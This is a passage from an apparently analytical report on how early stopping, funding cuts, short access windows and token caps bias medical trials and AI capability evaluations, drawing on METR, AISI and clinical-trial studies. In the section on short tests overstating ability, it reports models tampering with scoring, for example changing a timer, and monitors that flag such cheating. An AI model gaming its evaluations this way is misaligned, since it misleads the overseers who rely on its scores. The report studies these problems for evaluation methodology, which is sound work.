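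Williams and colleagues and Yerunkar and colleagues both classed a stop as scientific when the sponsor gave scientific and non-scientific reasons. Their non-scientific groups therefore exclude openly mixed cases but include any mixed cases in which the sponsor didn't mention the results. In Williams and colleagues' survey, 77 trials ended because of an unspecified business decision, more than twice as many as cited funding. Companies may have made some of these decisions because they had seen disappointing data.

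The 81 cardiovascular trials whose stated reason for stopping was COVID-19 probably stopped more independently of their results, since no trial's results affected when the pandemic began. But sponsors could still choose which interrupted trials to restart.

### The FAME trial

FAME was a large trial to test whether fluvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, prevents heart attacks and other cardiovascular events in elderly people. Its sponsor, Novartis, decided to end it in December 1999. The investigators had enrolled 1,208 patients, and another 286 eligible patients were waiting to join. Novartis feared that a similar trial of a rival drug, pravastatin, would finish first, and wanted to move the money to newer products. It told the chairman of the trial's steering committee orally, and the committee heard these reasons more than five weeks later.

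The investigators objected publicly that the decision had nothing to do with whether the drug worked, was safe or could still be tested. Evans and Pocock (2001), in *Societal responsibilities of clinical trial sponsors*, largely agreed. They accepted that nobody should prolong research that "is going nowhere", by which they meant trials with problems such as poor recruitment or bad organisation, but FAME could still have answered its question. Evans and Pocock asked whether a sponsor's loss of interest is a valid reason to stop and answered, "In general, we think not". Otherwise, business needs could override the science and the obligation to patients who had already joined.

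They also argued in Novartis's favour that doctors might not need two large trials of such similar drugs if one trial's results could apply to the whole class. As a compromise, Novartis could perhaps have followed the patients already enrolled and combined their results with those of the rival trial.

The decision to stop FAME seems to have been statistically independent of the trial's results. Novartis was worried about a competitor's timetable, and its stated reasons didn't mention those results. The objections to its decision are ethical, and the main scientific harm was lost information rather than bias. An AI developer that ended a safety evaluation because a competitor was about to release a similar model would be in much the same position.

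Some of the missing information arrived fairly soon. *Pravastatin in elderly individuals at risk of vascular disease (PROSPER)* (2002) reports a trial of 5,804 people aged 70 to 82, which was probably the rival trial. But evidence for older people who had not yet had a major cardiovascular event remained scarce for much longer. The Medical Republic's *Statins deliver for the over-70s* describes a 2026 trial as "long-awaited evidence" on that question. In that trial, atorvastatin, a third statin, reduced first major cardiovascular events by 30% but did not lengthen disability-free survival. FAME tested a different statin, so it is hard to say how much of this it would have settled.

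### Trials that stopped because the treatment seemed to work

The most widely discussed evidence of bias comes from trials that were stopped early because of good results. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), a study known as STOPIT-2, Bassler, Briel and colleagues compared such trials with others on the same questions that hadn't stopped early. They took the other trials from systematic reviews of the same treatments. Medical experts who couldn't see the results judged which trials were similar enough to compare. This left 91 trials that had stopped early and 424 others, on 63 questions.

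A trial's relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If a treatment reduced the risk by 20% in the other trials (a relative risk of 0.8), the reduction in the stopped trials would typically be 43% (a relative risk of 0.57). On 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the other trials showed no statistically significant benefit.

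The exaggeration depended heavily on the number of events, meaning patients who had the outcome the trial was counting, such as a heart attack. The large differences, with ratios of 0.75 or lower, came from stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (2005) surveyed 143 such trials and found a median of 66 events. After adjusting for the number of events, Bassler and colleagues found that having a formal statistical stopping rule made no clear difference to the exaggeration.

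The reported average ratio of 0.37 for stopped trials with fewer than 200 events covers only the comparisons with the largest exaggerations, those with ratios below 0.5, so it is a poor guide to a typical small trial. In eight of the 63 comparisons, the stopped trials found a smaller benefit than the trials that weren't stopped early, and in seven of those eight, the stopped trials had fewer than 200 events. With few events, results vary widely in both directions, and large exaggerations are more common.

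Several statisticians objected to comparing trials stopped early for benefit with other trials. In one of the letters published as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor likened this to putting patients in the treatment group after seeing that they have recovered. A trial stops for benefit only if its results are very good, so the stopped trials are bound to look better than the rest. In another letter, Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure and can't be judged from a subset of its results. They warned that leaving the stopped trials out of a combined analysis would itself cause bias.

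The two-batch example in section 4 partly supports both sides. Evaluations that stopped early reported an average failure rate 0.28 times the average from completed evaluations, but 0.34 times the true rate, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the error. Pooling all the runs removes the error, as the critics would expect, but that doesn't help someone who has only the report of a stopped evaluation.

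Gordon Guyatt, Dirk Bassler and Victor Montori replied for the STOPIT-2 team that the ideal comparison would be with trials that could not have stopped early. Such trials are rare, and published reports seldom identify them. When the team compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio was 0.85. They argued that the best figure might be anywhere from 0.71 to 0.85, and that the exaggeration was substantial in any case.

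Of the 424 comparison trials, 87% reported no planned stopping rule. This weakens the critics' objection somewhat, because a trial that could never have stopped early wasn't selected for its modest results. But a trial without a formal rule can still be stopped early. Walter and colleagues cite a survey of 894 trial plans in which 46 trials ended early for benefit or futility, 37 of them without a formal interim analysis or stopping rule.

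In a third letter, Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming accepted that trials stopped early for benefit tend to overestimate that benefit. They pointed out that statistical corrections exist, although researchers use them too rarely. They thought a modest, correctable overestimate was a poor reason to keep giving patients an inferior treatment for a life-threatening disease. AI evaluators rarely face this dilemma, because running the remaining tests takes time and money but doesn't usually deprive anyone of a treatment.

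The exaggeration comes from stopping at a favourable moment, so the figure of 0.71 doesn't apply to a trial that lost its funding. It is more relevant when a manager ends an AI evaluation after a reassuring first batch. The events in that case are the model's failures, and many safety evaluations record only a handful, far fewer than the 500 events below which medical trials showed their largest exaggerations.

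### The US grant terminations of 2025

Of 11,008 trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and active between 28 February and 15 August 2025, 383 (3.5%) lost their funding. These figures come from an analysis by a team led from Harvard Medical School, as summarised by CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. According to Scientific American, the cuts followed a drive by the Trump administration to save money and end studies "misaligned" with its priorities.

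The decisions to stop these trials were closer to being independent of their results than most stops attributed to low recruitment. The government objected to topics or costs, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it had seen interim results. But it didn't choose the trials at random. MedPath (2025) reports that 14.4% of infectious disease trials lost funding, about four times the overall rate. Each trial's estimate may still be right on average, even if researchers learn less about infectious diseases than about other subjects.

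The damage also depended on how far each trial had progressed. According to CIDRAP, 36% had finished collecting data, so they lost no precision, although losing the grant could still delay or prevent publication. More than a third were still recruiting, and 43 had stopped recruiting but were still active. News reports differ on whether the 74,000 participants they mention were in all 383 trials or only in those 43.

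AONL's *Thousands affected by cuts to NIH-funded clinical trials* (2025) adds that some grants later resumed, amid continuing lawsuits. Restored funding could introduce bias even though the original cuts had nothing to do with results. If researchers with promising data tried harder to recover their grants or found other sponsors more easily, the trials that eventually finished would overrepresent favourable results.

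### The missing comparison

The published accounts of the 2025 cuts count the affected trials and patients but don't compare their results with those of completed trials, and neither do the three registry surveys. Yerunkar and colleagues come closest. They analyzed serious adverse events (such as deaths and hospital stays) in trials that had stopped for non-scientific reasons. Patients who got the tested treatment had about the same risk as those who didn't (ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.44). But this compares two groups within the stopped trials, so it can't show whether the trials' results would have been different if they had continued.

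A direct test could repeat STOPIT-2 using trials that lost their funding instead of trials that stopped for benefit. If the standard view is right, the average ratio should be close to 1. The main obstacle is that few of these trials produce usable results. Yerunkar and colleagues started with 241 trials that had stopped for non-scientific reasons and could use only 14, because the others lacked a suitable results table or comparison group.

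Selective publication would also be a problem. Williams and colleagues found that journals had published the main results of 46% of the trials that stopped because of their own data, but only 14% of those that stopped for other reasons. If researchers mostly write up the small trials with striking results, the published results will exaggerate effects even if every decision to stop was independent of the data. Registry entries would be a better source, since 65% of the trials that stopped for other reasons had posted main results there. But the survey included only trials with some kind of results entry, so the share among all trials that stopped for other reasons is probably lower.

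### What carries over to AI evaluations

The arithmetic for medical trials applies directly to AI evaluations, since the proof in section 3 holds for both patients and runs of a model. Stated reasons for stopping should also be treated with caution in both fields. A reason such as "low recruitment" in a trial registry or "the access window closed" in an evaluation report may be true and still leave out that somebody had seen the results.

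The frequencies of these reasons for stopping medical trials don't apply to AI evaluations. Low recruitment accounts for more than half of the non-scientific stops in all three surveys, but among AI evaluations it mainly affects studies with human participants. Release dates and withdrawn access, which matter greatly in AI testing, have no close equivalent in medicine. The nearest is FAME, which ended because of a sponsor's commercial timetable.

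Medical researchers also have stronger reasons to believe that a funding decision was independent of the results. Evans and Pocock explain that most major trials have an independent monitoring committee, which examines the accumulating results in confidence. If the committee keeps those results from the sponsor, the results can't influence the sponsor's decision to withdraw funding. AI evaluations often lack such a barrier, as section 4 showed, so the medical presumption that a funding stop is harmless applies to them only if the evaluator can show that whoever stopped the work hadn't seen the results.

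Not all medical trials have this protection. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* (Fernandes, van der Lee and Offringa, 2009) covered trials involving children in eight leading journals. Of 32 trials that ended early, 21 reported having a monitoring committee, and only ten reported stopping guidelines set in advance.

Medical trials also differ from AI evaluations in having registries. ClinicalTrials.gov records how many patients a trial planned to enrol, how many it enrolled, and whether it stopped early. US law requires the sponsors of certain trials to post results within a year of collecting the final data for the main outcome, even if the trial stopped early, and they can be fined if they don't. Sponsors don't have to give a reason for stopping, and none was listed for about 10% of the terminated trials in Williams and colleagues' survey. But the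 researchers could count 905 terminated trials, whereas we found no way to calculate a rate for AI evaluations (section 2).

The treatment in a medical trial also usually stays the same, with exceptions such as the vaccine in section 1. Patients take the same tablets in the third year as in the first. The first 30% of a trial therefore tests nearly the same treatment as the full trial, whereas the first 30% of an AI evaluation may test a different model from the full evaluation, or a less skilled use of the same model.

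Randomised trials also have a control group. If the first patients to join are healthier than later ones, random assignment spreads them across both groups, so the comparison remains fair for patients of that kind. Many AI evaluations report a single model's success rate without a comparison, so if the easy tasks come first and testing stops early, nothing offsets the resulting overestimate. Comparing two models on the same tasks in the same order gives some of the protection of a control group, but only for the difference between them on those tasks.

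Unlike medical researchers, AI evaluators can often finish a stopped study later. The German and Californian trials that stopped for non-scientific reasons had run for a median of 974 days, and by then researchers may have lost touch with patients or missed measurements they can't recover. An evaluator with 140 runs left can complete them months later if the developer has kept the same version of the model and allows access to it.

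## Why do short windows and run limits tend to understate what a model can do?

A model's score depends partly on how well the evaluators use it, and they usually get better at this over days or weeks. If testing ends early, they measure the model before they have learned to use it well. A limit on tokens, time or cost can also cut off a single run that might have succeeded. Both effects usually make the model look weaker than it is, even when the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the results.

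### How elicitation changes a score

A language model only produces text, so to have it carry out a task, evaluators connect it to a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Guidelines from METR (2024) explain how to improve this setup. Evaluators start with a basic scaffold that lets the model reason step by step, use the command line and keep track of long tasks. They try it on practice tasks, then read the records of failed runs to work out why each one failed.

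A spurious failure is easy to fix and has little to do with the model's ability, as when a bug in the scaffold cuts off part of the instructions. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR calls a failure a tradeoff if the fix would help on one task but might hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks.

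The evaluators repair what they can, rerun the practice tasks and repeat. They stop when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with either all the major causes of failure or the five most important ones. They then run the real test, where they again repair spurious failures and rerun those tasks. They aim to estimate what someone could get the model to do with moderate further work. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

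Most of this work is slow because people have to read the records, and there can be a lot to fix. In 2024, METR reviewed 152 failed runs by GPT-4o and classed 51% of the failures as spurious, 45% as real and 5% as tradeoffs.

Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and half of the 60 failures are spurious. In the 70 runs without a spurious failure, the success rate is 40/70, or 57%. If the other 30 runs are otherwise similar, repairs should raise the score to about 57%. If access ends before the repairs, the score stays at 40%. Even an independent stop can leave the score too low in this way, because repairs change the success rate during the evaluation, which violates the third premise of the proof in section 3.

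METR's guidelines also allow evaluators to count a run with a spurious failure as a success instead of rerunning it. In the example, this gives a score of 70%, which is too high if some of the 30 runs would have failed anyway. An evaluator who runs out of time could at least report that the repaired score probably lies between 40% and 70%.

The choice of scaffold can change which model looks better. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate AI research papers. Models tended to stop before their time ran out, so the researchers tried a second scaffold that prevented them from stopping early and encouraged them to work piece by piece. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini then scored significantly higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1 with the first scaffold but lost to it with the second, so an evaluator with time for only one scaffold could have ranked either model first.

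### METR's experience from o1-preview onwards

METR ran into this problem with o1-preview in September 2024. It found the model no more capable than the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), o1-preview struggled to use tools and respond to feedback in basic scaffolds, and matched the best public model only in optimised scaffolds where it advised other agents.

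METR had reason to think the model could score higher, because its reasoning and planning seemed strong, small changes to the scaffold had produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The score was still improving when the work ended, so it was a lower bound on what the model could do.

METR had longer to test o3 in April 2025 but had the same reservation. It estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, which was above its projection from earlier models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had used only simple scaffolds and expected higher performance with more elicitation. The estimate was therefore probably too low, though readers could not tell by how much.

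Evaluators can be short of time even when no developer limits their access. In 2025, METR spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each of the downloadable DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested, presumably because its own staff's time was limited. It warned that other scaffolds might work much better.

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR made up for some of the missing time by asking OpenAI for information. OpenAI confirmed that it had shared any technique or internal tool it knew would drastically improve performance, though METR did not verify this. METR also tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual scaffold, but METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. It concluded that a better scaffold was unlikely to change its overall judgement.

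That conclusion was better supported than any METR could draw about o1-preview, partly because METR had spent years improving its scaffold and could reuse it. A short window probably leads evaluators to underestimate a new model most when it works differently from its predecessors, because their old tools and habits no longer suit it. The o1 series was the first that OpenAI trained for extended reasoning, and METR had little time to learn how to use it.

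### Limits inside a single run

Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work on each task. They may cap the hours, dollars, steps or tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) it can use. These limits keep costs down and make models easier to compare, but they end some attempts that might have succeeded.

Britain's AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracked how quickly they were getting better at hacking. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. It explains that without the cap, recent models succeed so often, even on the longest tasks, that it can't calculate a time horizon. The suite has six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed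 the cap.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many, when a model has to attack a whole simulated network. In its study of seven models on two such networks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI expects that models would do even better with more tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares results on the hacking tasks under different token caps. With 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours. The longest task in AISI's earlier post takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, but the difference is still very large.

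The effect is much smaller on some other tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual budgets for five public tests with larger ones. Most of the researchers work at AISI, so the study doesn't independently confirm AISI's hacking results, but it covers other subjects.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
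|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

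The gains on the two software tests were small, but the usual budgets there were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

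Other researchers have also found that additional tokens eventually bring little benefit. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that performance levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period it examined. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

An evaluator can check whether a token cap matters by plotting the share of runs that have succeeded by each token count, which McFadyen and colleagues call a cumulative success curve. If the curve flattens well before the cap, a higher cap would probably add little. If it is still rising at the cap, the score is only a lower bound. Even when the curve is flat, the score can understate what the model can do, because poor tools or a step limit may be holding it back.

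Run limits affect long tasks most. In AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, and it would use billions on a week's work. The pattern is loose, and GPT-5.5 solved five very long tasks with at most 2.5 million tokens each. But on one of AISI's simulated attacks, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

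McFadyen and colleagues agree that results at low budgets are useful for judging what attackers with little money could do, which is one defence of a low cap. But a low cap can also miss abilities that cost very little to use. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, which many criminals could afford.

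An outside evaluator may be limited more by access than by money. Suppose the developer allows 50 million tokens a day. The evaluator can make 20 attempts capped at 2.5 million tokens each, or one attempt with the full 50 million. The 20 attempts allow a fairly precise estimate of what the model can do under the cap. What it can do with 50 million tokens may matter more, but a single attempt allows only a very imprecise estimate of that.

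### Twenty runs, nine of them unfinished

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at breaking into a practice computer, with a cap of 2 million tokens each. Eight succeed. Three fail for good, perhaps because the model locks itself out. The other nine are still working when they hit the cap.

The success rate under the cap is 8/20, or 40%. That is the right estimate of how often the model succeeds with 2 million tokens. With unlimited tokens, the success rate for these 20 runs could be anywhere from 40%, if all nine unfinished runs would have failed, to 17/20, or 85%, if all nine would have succeeded. Allowing for chance with so few runs, the true rate with unlimited tokens could be from about 19% to 97%.

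Leaving out the unfinished runs gives 8/11, or 73%. This assumes the unfinished runs would have succeeded as often as the finished ones, but the quick successes may have been the easy cases. Leaving out runs can also remove a whole type of task. When METR discarded the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours.

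The nine unfinished runs are right-censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that they had neither succeeded nor failed when observation ended. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They know how long each patient has survived so far, but not how long the patient will live. Statistical methods called survival analysis use this partial information instead of counting such patients as dead or leaving them out.

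If every unfinished run stops at the same cap, survival analysis also gives 40% at the cap. It is more useful when runs stop at different points, as they would if a developer withdrew access while some runs had only just started. Suppose the totals are the same, but five of the nine unfinished runs lost access after 1 million tokens:

| | Runs observed | Succeeded | Failed for good | Lost access at the end | Still going |
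|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First million tokens | 20 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Second million tokens | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

In the first million tokens, 4 of 20 runs (20%) succeeded and 15 of 20 (75%) were still undecided. The evaluator could follow ten of those 15 further, and four of the ten (40%) succeeded in the second million. The estimated success rate with 2 million tokens is therefore

0.20 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50, or 50%.

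Counting all nine unfinished runs as failures would give a success rate of 40%. That is too low even as an estimate of success under the 2-million-token cap, because five of the runs were stopped before they reached it.

Statisticians call this the Aalen–Johansen method. The better-known Kaplan–Meier method allows only one kind of ending, so an evaluator using it would have to treat the three permanent failures as runs that might have succeeded later. That gives an estimate of 52% here, and the error grows as permanent failures become more common.

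The 50% figure also depends on the five interrupted runs being similar to the ten that continued. It would be too high if the evaluator had started the hardest tasks last. It could be too high or too low if a monitor had ended the five runs because of something the model did, as in Anthropic's new test conditions (section 4).

Survival analysis can't show what would have happened beyond the cap. In the second version of the example, an estimated 30% of runs would still be undecided after 2 million tokens, so the success rate with unlimited tokens could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how runs behave past that point.

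*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the simplest assumption, that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, so its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 59 minutes. If 59 minutes were its half-life, it should have an 80% chance on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR's measured figure was 15 minutes, so the assumption fits fairly well in this case.

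But that pattern describes how success falls as tasks get longer, not how likely an unfinished run is to succeed if it gets more tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, so each extra million adds less. Assuming a constant rate after the cap would overstate the unfinished runs' chances of success. Section 8 covers better ways to predict their outcomes.

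An evaluator can use these methods only if the data show why each run ended. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can develop other agents, records whether each run finished or ran out of budget, and whether the agent cheated. METR's guidelines treat a run stopped by a wrongly set limit as a spurious failure, which the evaluator should repair. METR counted unfinished runs as failures when it plotted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results against tokens used, but this probably had little effect at the full budget because the curve had nearly flattened.

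### Which tests go missing

When an evaluation stops early, the slow tests are usually the least complete. Suppose an evaluator starts 20 one-hour tasks and 20 two-day tasks at the same time, and access ends after one day. If the model would succeed on 80% of the one-hour tasks and 30% of the two-day tasks, the evaluator will report a success rate of 80% instead of 55%.

The reported success rate is too high in this case, but the evaluation may still understate the danger. A model that succeeds on 30% of the slow tasks might be able to attack a company's network without help, and the evaluator has no evidence about that. Losing slow tests can therefore make a model look stronger when judged by its average score, but weaker when judged by the most difficult thing it can do.

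Even when evaluators finish slow tests, they get little evidence from them. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and people had to score the results by hand. METR ran only two attempts at each project with the later checkpoint and three with an earlier one. All ten failed, although one made notable progress. If the testing had ended a day or two earlier, these tests would have been easy to drop.

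A model may also do something only late in a run. If it starts looking for a forbidden route only after 5 million tokens, evaluators who cap runs at 2.5 million will never see this. They would need longer runs, because more runs under the same cap only help to find rare behaviour that occurs before the cap.

A run that ends too soon can also leave part of a test untried. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network called Cooling Tower to test whether models could attack industrial control systems. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so it wasn't necessarily bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version later completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That success came from a better model rather than a longer test, but it shows that the earlier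 failure was weak evidence about the industrial part.

### When a short test overstates ability

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is, and evaluators need time to find those too. Cheating is probably the most important. According to OpenAI, METR found that o3 cheated in about 1% of all attempts. In one task, making a calculation run faster, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer. Without a review, those attempts would have looked like outstanding results.

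Checking runs for cheating takes human effort even when a model screens them first. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Staff read all 27 and judged that 14 were actual cheating. Counting those 14 as failures reduced the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. If the evaluation window had closed before the review, METR would have had to choose between the higher figure and one that might have been too low because it counted 13 false alarms as failures.

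Excluding faulty tasks had the opposite effect. METR reviewed failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and found seven tasks with problems such as unclear instructions. Leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this procedure is highly biased because it examined only failures. Reviewing only failed runs finds errors that hurt the model but misses errors that helped it, which show up in successful runs. If an evaluation ends after only one kind of run has been reviewed, the score can be too high or too low depending on which kind was reviewed first.

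Automatic scoring can also be too generous. *METR Research Update* describes 18 real programming tasks on which AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that was hard to use as it was, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. The sample is small, but an evaluator with no time for human review would have missed these problems.

Generous rules for repeated attempts can have a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the best one. Scores fell on most of the tests when they counted only the first or last answer. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting the best answer makes sense for hacking, where an attacker can see whether the break-in worked, but it is too generous when the user can't tell which answer is right.

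A short test can also favour the model in a comparison with people. On a small set of papers in *PaperBench*, o1 was ahead of the human researchers at first, but it made little further progress after the first hour, and the humans had overtaken it by the end. If the comparison had stopped after an hour, the model would have appeared better than the humans.

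## What happens when a study of people using AI loses money, time or participants?

A study that loses participants at random gives a less precise result, and one that ends weeks early measures a different outcome. Losing money can do more damage than either, because lower pay may drive away the people whom AI helps most. METR's second study of software developers had this problem. A laboratory trial run by the non-profit Active Site reached its planned end, so its results show what would have been lost by stopping early.

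### Why these studies outlast a model release

Human uplift studies usually assign people at random to work with or without AI, so a large difference between the groups' results is probably due to the AI. Safety studies usually test whether AI helps novices do something dangerous. METR's developer studies also assign AI at random, but they measure how much it speeds up programming, which matters for safety because faster programming could speed up AI development.

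In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of studies of people using AI, and concluded that a rigorous study of long tasks may take months or years from design to completion. Researchers have to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and find suitable people. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the Active Site trial, writes in a post for METR that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. An evaluator can also rerun an automated test on the next model, whereas a human study needs a new group of participants.

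The model may change during the study too. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began refusing many more requests after an update. If everyone in the AI group gets an update at once, the comparison with the other group remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product.

### METR's second developer study

Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* describes METR's first study, which took place in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

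METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools (METR, 2026). It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

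Both intervals for the second study include zero, but METR's main concern was which developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates.

Suppose developers have 100 equally long tasks. AI reduces the time needed by 40% on 40 of them and by 5% on the other 60, an average saving of 19%. If the developers withhold 30 of the 40 tasks that AI helps with most, the average saving in the study falls to 10%. That figure is correct for the tasks they submitted, but METR wanted the average for all 100.

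When developers abandon tasks after the random assignment, the comparison itself becomes unfair. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when METR told them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they mostly gave up on slow tasks, the remaining tasks without AI would look too quick, and AI would seem to save less time than it did.

METR's argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with. Developers in the first study misjudged the average effect by about 40 percentage points, which gives some reason to doubt this, but people can be wrong about the average and still know which tasks benefit most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest.

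This is weak support, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly to get a larger difference and didn't calculate the uncertainty. TFD also roughly estimated the effect of the missing data. If half the developers and tasks were missing and resembled those with the largest gains, the overall speedup would rise from 6% to about 20%. TFD warns that such a calculation can't truly correct for people and tasks that were never in the data. METR is probably right that its estimates are too low, but nobody can say by how much.

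### Did METR stop the study?

In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) writes that METR "couldn't complete" the study. METR says it is changing the design because the data give an unreliable signal. Its announcement doesn't mention a lack of funds or a planned number of tasks that it failed to reach. It is more precise to say that METR published the results it had and decided to redesign the study. In the terms of section 1, the unreliable signal was a scientific reason, and there is no evidence that the study was curtailed.

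METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It could also set the tasks itself, which would prevent developers from withholding them. Or it could assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to take part.

Meanwhile, researchers have to rely more on people's own reports. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI made them three times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff in METR's later study at Anthropic gave estimates of up to 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence. Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but METR's first study showed that such beliefs can be far from measured results.

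### Lower pay or reliance on AI?

METR cut pay at about the same time as AI tools improved, so comparing its two studies can't separate the effects. METR thinks developers stayed away or withheld tasks mainly because they expected more from AI, and that lower pay also contributed. The withheld tasks support this view. Lower pay could explain why fewer people joined, but the hourly rate was the same with and without AI, so lower pay alone doesn't explain why developers held back the tasks that AI would have helped with most.

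The effect of pay also depends on how much developers rely on AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The extra 18 hours would have earned $900 at the new rate of $50 an hour and $2,700 at the old rate of $150. A developer who refuses the extra work for $900 might accept it for $2,700, but with worse AI tools, working without AI would add fewer hours. METR could measure the effect of pay by randomly offering some developers $50 an hour and others $150.

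Pay may also affect how well people work. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that incentives may dramatically affect participants' performance. A funder can therefore bias a study without having seen any results. If researchers respond to a budget cut by lowering pay, the people who leave may be those for whom AI makes the most difference. METR expects the problem to become more expensive to solve, because working without AI will take more and more extra effort.

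### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Of the 153 participants, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked with low-risk materials and received no instruction in how to do the tasks.

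The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the AI group.

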